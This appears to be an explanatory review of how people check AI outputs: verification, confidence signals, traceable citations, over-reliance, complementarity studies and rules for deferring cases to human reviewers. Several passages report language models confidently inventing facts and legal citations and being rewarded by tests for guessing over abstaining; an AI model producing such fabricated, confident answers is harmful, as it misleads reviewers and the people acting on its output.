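# Human-AI systems with built-in verification, uncertainty signals and traceable reasoning

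## What these systems are and how their errors arise

A hybrid is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. For example, a doctor may consult a program that answers questions about treatment guidelines, or a lawyer may file a brief that a chatbot helped to write. In most hybrids, the AI system produces an output and a person, the reviewer, accepts, corrects or rejects it. Designers want the AI's mistakes to be found before anyone acts on them. Their three main means are verification of the output, signals of uncertainty, and reasoning that the reviewer can trace back to its sources. A good model is not enough, because a model's accuracy does not establish that the clinician using it reasons more accurately, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinicians who work with AI.

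### From an answer to a decision

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a system that answers clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Its instructions require the model to attach a word-for-word quotation from a guideline to every clinical claim. One answer, from the model claude-opus-5, recommended counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy). The attached quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth-week start.

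Suppose the screen also shows a confidence of 90%. A hurried clinician sees a high number and a real guideline sentence with the right dose, and accepts the whole claim. A more careful one compares the claim with the quotation phrase by phrase, notices that the quotation doesn't support the starting week, and opens the guideline. She will probably find the starting week there, and will have spent time confirming something true. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model search the sections that claude-opus-5 had read, it found the missing evidence for most of the partly supported claims. But nothing on the screen showed her whether the model had made up the starting week. The 90% didn't help, because it applied to the whole answer and her doubt was about a few words of it.

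### What each element contributes

Verification means that a person, a second model or an ordinary program checks the output before it takes effect. A program can test, for example, whether a quotation occurs in the cited document. Most important, the check should draw on something other than the answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* calls for verification that is independent of the system's fluency or confidence, and cites an evaluation of ten language models that shows why. When the evaluators asked "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information, the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

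A trademark case in New York shows how a check without that independence can fail. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. After later filings also contained false citations, the court entered a default judgment against his client, and it later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In an Illinois case, several people at the firm read the filing but missed the error, and none of them had the job of verifying it. The partner who drafted it with ChatGPT expected colleagues to review it, while lead counsel, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review.

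Uncertainty signalling means that the system indicates how likely its answer is to be wrong, with a percentage, a verbal label, a list of alternatives or a refusal to answer. This helps reviewers decide which answers to check. If they have time for only ten out of a hundred, they do better to check the ten most doubtful, provided that the system signals less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Whether it does so needs testing for each task. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that when a model describes its own answer as "highly likely", the phrase is also model output, and how it relates to accuracy is an empirical question.

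Traceable reasoning means that the user can follow an answer back to the evidence and steps that led to it. This makes checking less work, because the reviewer compares a claim with a passage instead of researching the question afresh. It also helps the reviewer locate an error. In the aspirin case, comparing the claim with the quotation revealed the exact words in doubt. However, a claim can match its source and still be wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date. Citations can also reassure people who never read them; Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers treated the mere presence of citations as proof.

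A confidence percentage or a quotation stops an error only if the reviewer or an automatic rule acts on it. Evaluations of these designs should therefore measure the reviewer's decisions.

### Four outcomes of a reviewed answer

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The percentages in the table come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of trials.

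| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer right** | Right answer used (54.2% of trials) | Under-reliance (20.8%) |
| **AI answer wrong** | Over-reliance (15.3%) | Error caught (9.7%) |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Under-reliance was more common among the car buyers because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, which gave them more chances to reject it. They rejected about 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. Each fault's share of all trials measures the total damage it did, while the share of wrong advice accepted measures how well the buyers caught errors. The table also shows that people and AI together were right on at most 63.9% of trials, even if every caught error led to the right judgement, while the AI's advice alone was right on 75%.

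Some researchers define the terms more strictly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) the person answers first, then sees the advice, and over-reliance covers only the cases in which a person who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer. The strict version isolates harm that the advice caused. The broad version also counts errors that the person would have made alone. Studies of question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) use the strict version, and found under-reliance on 3.9% of the occasions when the AI could have helped and over-reliance on 1.7% of the occasions when the team had started out right. Nobody should set those figures beside the 28% and 61% above. They have different denominators, and the strict count needs a first answer from the person, which many workplaces never record. (Some doctors do form one by habit. General-practice trainees in Germany, interviewed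 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically worked out their own diagnoses before asking a language model to challenge them.)

Reliance is what people do with a particular answer, and it is also distinct from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A person may distrust a system but follow it anyway because they are short of time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of these tested novices. Results from lay participants pricing cars may carry over poorly to radiologists or judges.

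Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it, is one of several causes of over-reliance. A clinician shows automation bias if she reads the aspirin quotation, sees that the starting week is missing and accepts it anyway because the system is usually right. A clinician who lacks the training to notice the omission also over-relies on the system, but a warning to be more vigilant will not help her. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss sound advice because it came from a machine. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this aversion grows after disappointing early experiences, for example when a model gives different answers to nearly identical questions.

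### Why a fluent answer can be false

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in written language. Its core is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the function assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The system picks one, appends it, and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the numbers so that the function predicts real text well. Further stages shape the model into an assistant that answers questions.

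Pretraining teaches a language model to produce plausible text, and much plausible text is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The model formatted each date correctly because training text contains many examples of dates. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern, so unless the training text included it often enough for the model to learn it, the model can only produce a plausible date.

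In a later version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned the intuition into a lower bound. They begin with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and erroneous, where half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as such a sorter if one counts as valid whatever it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. The sorter's mistakes then imply a minimum rate of false output:

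$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err<sub>sort</sub> is the sorter's error rate, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero, and for people absent from the training text the sorter can do no better than chance. A related theorem shows that, for facts with no pattern, the model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong. Models make almost no errors on country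 capitals, which appear throughout the training text.

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining and assumes that the training text contains no errors, though real text does. Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer. Later training reduces false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, this scoring put OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Human raters may add to the problem during later training. *On the Fundamental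 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards the confident style.

For the same reason, fluent writing gives a reviewer little evidence that a claim is true. Models learn regular patterns such as grammar, tone and layout best, so they get these right even when the facts are wrong. Legal citations, for example, are easy to fake because they always have the same format, and the only way to know whether a case exists is to check, according to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court documents with AI fabrications (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). His database had 1,600 entries at the time of that report and 1,870 by 11 August 2026, according to Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*. Sugar adds that newer tools often invent quotations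 from real cases or slightly distort what a court held, which is harder to spot than a made-up case name.

Expertise helps users catch errors, but only to a limited extent. Passerini and colleagues note that people easily detect an LLM's errors in subjects they know well, which are the subjects they least need to ask about. Experts also do not reliably notice weak sourcing. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, which tested answers from GPT-4o and other sources to complex medical dilemmas, physicians' satisfaction with an answer did not correlate with the objective quality of its citations.

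### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced the problem of relying on human checkers long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and it tends to be needed when conditions are abnormal and the operator must be more skilled than average. Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also monitor a system poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without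 noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the computer is installed because it does the job better than the operator, who must then judge whether it is doing the job properly.

Greater reliability therefore gives reviewers less practice at catching errors. If an AI system is wrong once in four answers, a reviewer who reads 40 a day sees ten errors and stays in practice. If it is wrong once in a thousand, the same reviewer goes about five weeks between errors, and every check in between makes checking seem less necessary. The total harm may well be far lower, but the errors that remain are more likely to get through. The half-hour limit for plant operators watching a dial does not apply directly to someone reading written answers, but Bainbridge's design advice is more applicable. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to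 make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, whereas a language model that invents a birthday in the requested format makes an error that is hard to notice.

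## Deciding whether a person and an AI should share the task

Adding a reviewer to an AI system takes time and can make the results worse. So before deciding how the review should work, a designer needs to know whether the person and the AI together will do better than the alternatives, which are usually the person alone and the AI alone.

### Two comparisons

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It achieves synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this comparison using loss, a measure of error, so synergy requires the team's loss to be lower than both the person's and the AI's.

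Which comparison matters depends on whether the task could be fully automated. A court that will have a person decide in any case only needs augmentation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for rulings against defendants who had not responded. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than without it, and 24% to 34% faster on most of the legal requirements. That is a good reason for the court to adopt the assistant. It doesn't show whether the assistant would have done as well without a reviewer, which an organisation that is free to automate would want to know.

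The two comparisons gave different results in a trial of medical diagnosis in late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and the rest had only those resources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not establish that access to GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

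The model had human help even when it worked "alone". The researchers had refined the prompt over several attempts, and the model received a tidy case summary with history, examination and test results, which somebody has to produce in a real clinic. Meanwhile, 29 of the 50 physicians used LLMs less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one, and Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped them. Still, the physicians gained little from access to a system that could outscore them by a wide margin. Later results vary. According to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, McDuff and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with an LLM than without one, and Brodeur and colleagues found that a newer reasoning model outperformed physicians on several benchmarks, including real emergency cases.

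### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Suppose the AI answers every case and a reviewer then accepts or changes each answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. An error counts as corrected only if the final answer is right.

Of all cases, a share *a* start out right, and the reviewer leaves a(1 − f) of them right. A share 1 − a start out wrong, and the reviewer puts (1 − a)h of them right. Accuracy after review is therefore

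$$a(1-f) + (1-a)h \;=\; a + (1-a)h - af$$

and review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)h > af, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. She fixes 40 cases and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. To break even at 90% accuracy, she must be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, she must be 99 times as likely. Even a reviewer who corrected every error at that level would lower accuracy if she spoiled more than about 1% of the right answers.

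Real values of *h* and *f* are available for some clinical tasks. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The counts for two of these studies are as follows.

| | Worked example | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
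| AI accuracy alone | 90% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| AI errors corrected | 40 of 100 | 203 of 306 | 1,199 of 2,865 |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 45 of 900 | 249 of 1,242 | 424 of 7,715 |
| *h*/*f* needed | 9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| *h*/*f* achieved | 8 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy after review | 89.5% | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors but also overturned 20% of its correct answers, so their review made its results worse overall. The endoscopists corrected only 42% of the AI's errors but overturned just 5.5% of its correct answers, and they improved its results by seven points. An evaluation that reported only the share of errors corrected would have wrongly ranked the radiologists above the endoscopists.

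People can do much more damage than this by rejecting a model's right answers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were deceptive were right 76% of the time, even with help from a model that was right about 90% of the time. They must have rejected at least one in seven of the model's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

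The inequality can be applied to any group of cases. Review may not satisfy it across all cases but still satisfy it for those where the AI is unsure, which is why many systems send only those to a person. The inequality doesn't account for the reviewer's time, and it gives every mistake equal weight.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made the first large attempt to say how often combining people and AI pays off. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two average scores in units of the spread of scores:

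$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. On average, the hybrids did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) built a system of AI agents that finds and reads new experiments, extracts the numbers and updates the averages. It covers only generative AI, so it overlaps very little with the earlier collection. As of October 26, 2026, it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Hybrids beat people alone by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), which puts the average hybrid above about 70% of people working alone if scores follow a bell curve. Hybrids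 did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

The second number comes from much less data, 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The experiments that did may differ from the rest. Eight of the 54 were outliers, and without them the deficit shrinks to −0.20. Part of the deficit may also be an artefact, because taking the higher of two noisy averages makes the baseline look slightly better than it is. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished.

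Neither average is much use for predicting the result of a particular task. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. In one example from the 2024 paper, researchers tested several tasks with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the hybrid 69%, which was worse than the AI's 73%. On classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the hybrid 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Across all the studies they collected, hybrids showed synergy when the person was the stronger party (g = 0.46) and losses when the AI was (g = −0.54). If that pattern holds, synergy will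 get harder to achieve as models improve.

They also found losses on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and a gain on tasks where people created content (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of the systems that concern a reviewer, such as those for diagnosis, legal review and fact-checking, involve decisions.

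In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the labour, so that the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, showed more augmentation and more synergy. Experiments in which the AI explained its answer showed more augmentation, although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. These analyses are exploratory. The features studied overlap across experiments, the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, and nobody assigned experiments to have explanations or not. A designer could reasonably try dividing the labour, but shouldn't count on it to improve results.

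*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests one reason why it might help to have people work on separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been chance. People who worked on separate parts did not show this gap, probably because they saw no wrong answer to adopt.

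In an automated review, if an agent wrongly discards a paper at the start, no later step will recover it. The three authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves as a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers. However, zero errors in 30 is compatible with errors in up to about a tenth of papers, and two models can misread a paper in the same way. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed work, so most of the AI systems covered are probably older than anything a designer would now deploy. The safest conclusion is that a person helped by AI usually does better than the person alone, and that anyone who hopes to beat the AI as well should measure how the person and the AI each perform alone.

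### Teams that beat both

*AI, Take the Wheel*, the 2026 study of question-answering teams, is an example of synergy in which the AI systems were the stronger party. Over 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports how often each party was right on the questions they answered together:

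| Who answers | Right |
|---|---|
| People, before seeing any AI answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two, picked with hindsight on each question | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The third line is a demanding baseline, because nobody can know in advance which system will be right on a given question. At least one party started with the right answer on 81.2% of questions, and the final answers were right slightly more often than that, so some discussions must have produced a right answer that no party had at first.

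These teams differed from those in the usual experiment in several ways. The players were experts, and they settled on their own answer before seeing the AI's. They had two AI systems with different strengths, and could learn from whether the two agreed. When players said they had followed the systems' agreement, they were always right, compared with only about half the time when they went by the systems' stated confidence. They also found out quickly whether they had been right. Over the tournament, their success at picking the right system when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75%.

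The questions helped too. Their writers designed them so that neither side could answer easily alone and each side's strengths would cover the other's gaps, which few workplaces can arrange. The 16 AI systems also ranged from about 30% to 80% accuracy, and the draft rules prevented every team from choosing the best one. An organisation free to use the strongest system on every question might have come within a couple of points of the teams without involving any people. The study observed play without varying one feature at a time, so it can't show which feature produced the gain.

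### Formal conditions for complementarity

Three papers from 2026 try to state in general when a person and an AI together can outperform either alone. Their approaches differ, but in all three the answer depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes.

Campagner and colleagues examine how disagreements between the person and the AI are resolved. Human Correction holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition with the roles swapped. If the hybrid always keeps an answer on which the two agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also the more accurate party, Human Correction alone is enough. It is then equivalent to the review inequality, which requires the person to rightly win more disagreements than she wrongly wins.

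Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of their seven clinical studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction failed. This seems to have happened because clinicians overrode the AI freely, and mostly when it was right. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 1,339 times out of 2,016 (66%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave in 169 times out of 1,188 (14%). These counts fit that explanation better than the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. All four studies used simulated AI advice, though, which may have affected how seriously clinicians took it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten datasets, likewise finds that people seldom change their minds when correct AI advice contradicts them. It tested an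 alternative in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. On cases where the AI was right, this arrangement was right 10.4 percentage points more often than a person taking advice.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) ask how much the AI knows that the person doesn't. Their example is a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. One alarm means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both raise the alarm and they drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. If both looked at the same X-ray, the second alarm adds much less, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too sure.

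They call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Precision, written τ, is the inverse of a signal's variance, so a higher τ means better information: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI. A person who neglects the correlation has an expected squared error of

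$$L_{\text{hybrid}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A}\left(1 + 2\lambda\cdot\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A}\right)$$

compared with 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. The fraction before the bracket is the error she would have if the two sources really were independent, and the bracket is the factor by which the overlap raises it.

Even a weak AI helps if λ is below one half, but a weak AI does harm if λ is above it. With τ₀ and τ_H set to 1 and λ to 0.67, for instance, the person does best without advice until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, the hybrid does best from there to about 1.10, and the AI alone does best beyond that. If λ is above 0.75, the hybrid never does best. The AI alone eventually overtakes the hybrid because the person keeps giving her own information too much weight, and as the AI improves, this hurts the result more compared with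 just using the AI's answer. Someone who weighed the two sources correctly would always improve on the AI's answer, so the model predicts eventual automation only if people do not get better at using AI. The model assumes normally distributed signals, and measuring λ in real tasks is left to future work.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, state the condition in terms of error correlation, the tendency of the person and the AI to be wrong on the same items. They derive a threshold above which no rule for combining two answers and two confidence scores can beat the better party. If both fail on the same items, there are few useful disagreements, and in those that remain neither side has much evidence. Their simple approximation sets the threshold equal to the two parties' shared accuracy, but it holds only near 50% accuracy, so it doesn't give a reliable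 limit for a system that is right nine times in ten. The result also doesn't cover discussion that generates new answers, as happened in the quiz teams.

### Keeping a person without an accuracy gain

Even when the inequality implies that a reviewer lowers accuracy, an organisation may still want one, partly for accountability. Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) observe that designers usually give people the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons, and ask whether this is appropriate when the person is the less reliable party. A named person can explain a decision, and a court can sanction her for it. But being answerable for an output does not enable her to check it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can compare a citation with the record, but nothing in a brief points to the controlling case that it left out. Finding that omission means redoing the research.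 A lawyer who signs after reading only the draft therefore takes responsibility for omissions she had no means of detecting. Accountability supports review only where the reviewer has the time and the sources to check the output.

A second reason is that some errors are much worse than others. If correcting an error prevents harm C and spoiling a right answer causes harm D, the condition becomes (1 − a)hC > afD. In the worked example, 40 corrections outweigh 45 spoiled answers if the average corrected error is more than 1.125 times as harmful as the average spoiled answer. A reviewer who mostly stops fatal overdoses and mostly spoils harmless details would easily meet this condition. At 99% accuracy, with the same reviewer, the errors would have to be more than 12 times as harmful.

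*h* probably won't stay the same, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors get rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can therefore cost more than checking mediocre output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves, and adds that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity. Volume also matters, because if AI triples the applications reaching an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. A designer who keeps a reviewer to catch rare disasters needs to measure how many of them the reviewer catches, since performance on ordinary errors may be a poor guide to this.

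Conditions also change, and the AI's measured accuracy no longer applies when a guideline is revised or a hospital starts to see a new kind of patient. A person may notice the change, and may also know things about a case that never reach the AI. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trip to the cinema without knowing that he has just broken his leg. But people also see such exceptions where there are none. In the four clinical studies without synergy, clinicians who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right. An organisation that worries mainly about change could instead have people re-examine a random sample of cases and watch for a fall in accuracy. That would detect a gradual shift without putting every correct answer at risk of being wrongly overruled, but it wouldn't help an individual patient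 whose circumstances the AI has missed.

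## Deciding which cases go to the person

Many hybrid systems send only some cases to a person, or give some cases more human attention than others. How well this works depends on how the system picks the cases and how well the person handles those cases, which are usually harder than average.

### Ways of dividing the cases

In the simplest arrangement, the AI answers every case and attaches a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the answer takes effect without review. Otherwise, the system defers, passing the case to a person to decide.

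Risk triage can keep a person on every case and use the AI's risk score to decide whether one person or two will look at it. Breast screening suits this approach because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although very few of the women screened have cancer.

Learned deferral adds a second model used only to route cases to the AI or the person. A low confidence score shows at best that the AI is likely to be wrong, and the person may be just as likely to be wrong too. Developers therefore train the second model on past cases for which they know the AI's output, the person's answer and the correct answer. For each new case, the model predicts whether the person or the AI will do better.

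### The threshold rule

Deferring a case is worthwhile if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the expected cost of a human error plus the cost of the review:

$$p_{\text{AI}}(x)\,C_{\text{AI}} \;>\; p_{\text{H}}(x)\,C_{\text{H}} + r$$

Here p<sub>AI</sub>(x) and p<sub>H</sub>(x) are the probabilities that the AI and the person get case *x* wrong, C<sub>AI</sub> and C<sub>H</sub> are the costs of those errors, and *r* is the cost of the person's time and any delay. If an error costs the same amount *C* whoever makes it, the rule becomes p<sub>AI</sub> − p<sub>H</sub> > r/C. For example, if an error costs $500 and a review costs $20, the system should defer when the AI's probability of being wrong is more than 4 percentage points higher than the person's.

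Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 and gets 2% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 30% of those wrong. A person would get 10% of all 1,000 wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person decides everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI defers the 200, person errs on 10% of them | 16 | 20 | 36 |
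| AI defers the 200, person errs on 25% of them | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| AI defers 200, but its confidence carries no information | 61 | 20 | 81 |

In the third row, deferral removes more than half of the AI's errors, even though the person is less accurate than the AI overall. But cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. A person who is wrong on 10% of all cases could be wrong on 25% of the unsure ones, if she is wrong on about 6% of the rest. Her overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether the third or fourth row applies. In the fourth row, 200 reviews prevent ten errors instead of 40, so each prevented error costs $400 in reviews instead of $100, which is barely worth paying to avoid a $500 error. If she were wrong on more than 30% of the unsure cases, deferral would add errors.

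In the last row, the AI is wrong on 7.6% of cases whether its confidence is high or low. Deferral then sends a random fifth of the cases to the person, who is less accurate, and total errors rise to about 81, more than the AI makes alone. So before setting a threshold, a designer needs to know how often the AI is wrong at each confidence level, which varies a lot between methods of producing confidence scores, and how often the person is wrong on the same cases.

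### Splitting fact-checking between people and an AI

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made both measurements. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had an AI and people rate whether each was accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

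The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That gain amounts to about 30 more right answers. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average, so the 280 took around 1,500 ratings, or 50 per extra right answer. Raters did about 25 an hour, so each extra right answer took about two hours of work. Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. But the hybrid beat the AI at a range of thresholds, so the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

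A system that defers a case can still show the person what it found. The researchers gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output to see which parts helped, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table gives results for six of the nine aided groups on the 280 deferred sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean statistically significant differences from the unaided raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
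|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear difference (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear difference | No clear difference |

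Only the search results with quotations raised raters' accuracy across the deferred sentences. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but it misled them when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that this could happen. Deferral makes this problem worse because it selects the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable. The verdict was wrong on four in ten of the deferred sentences. The quotations may still have helped because the AI sometimes found relevant pages but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

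With quotations and a majority vote, the hybrid was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, up from 89.3%. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, since the researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A threshold and screen layout that suit novices may therefore need changing once they have had some practice.

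### Training a model to defer

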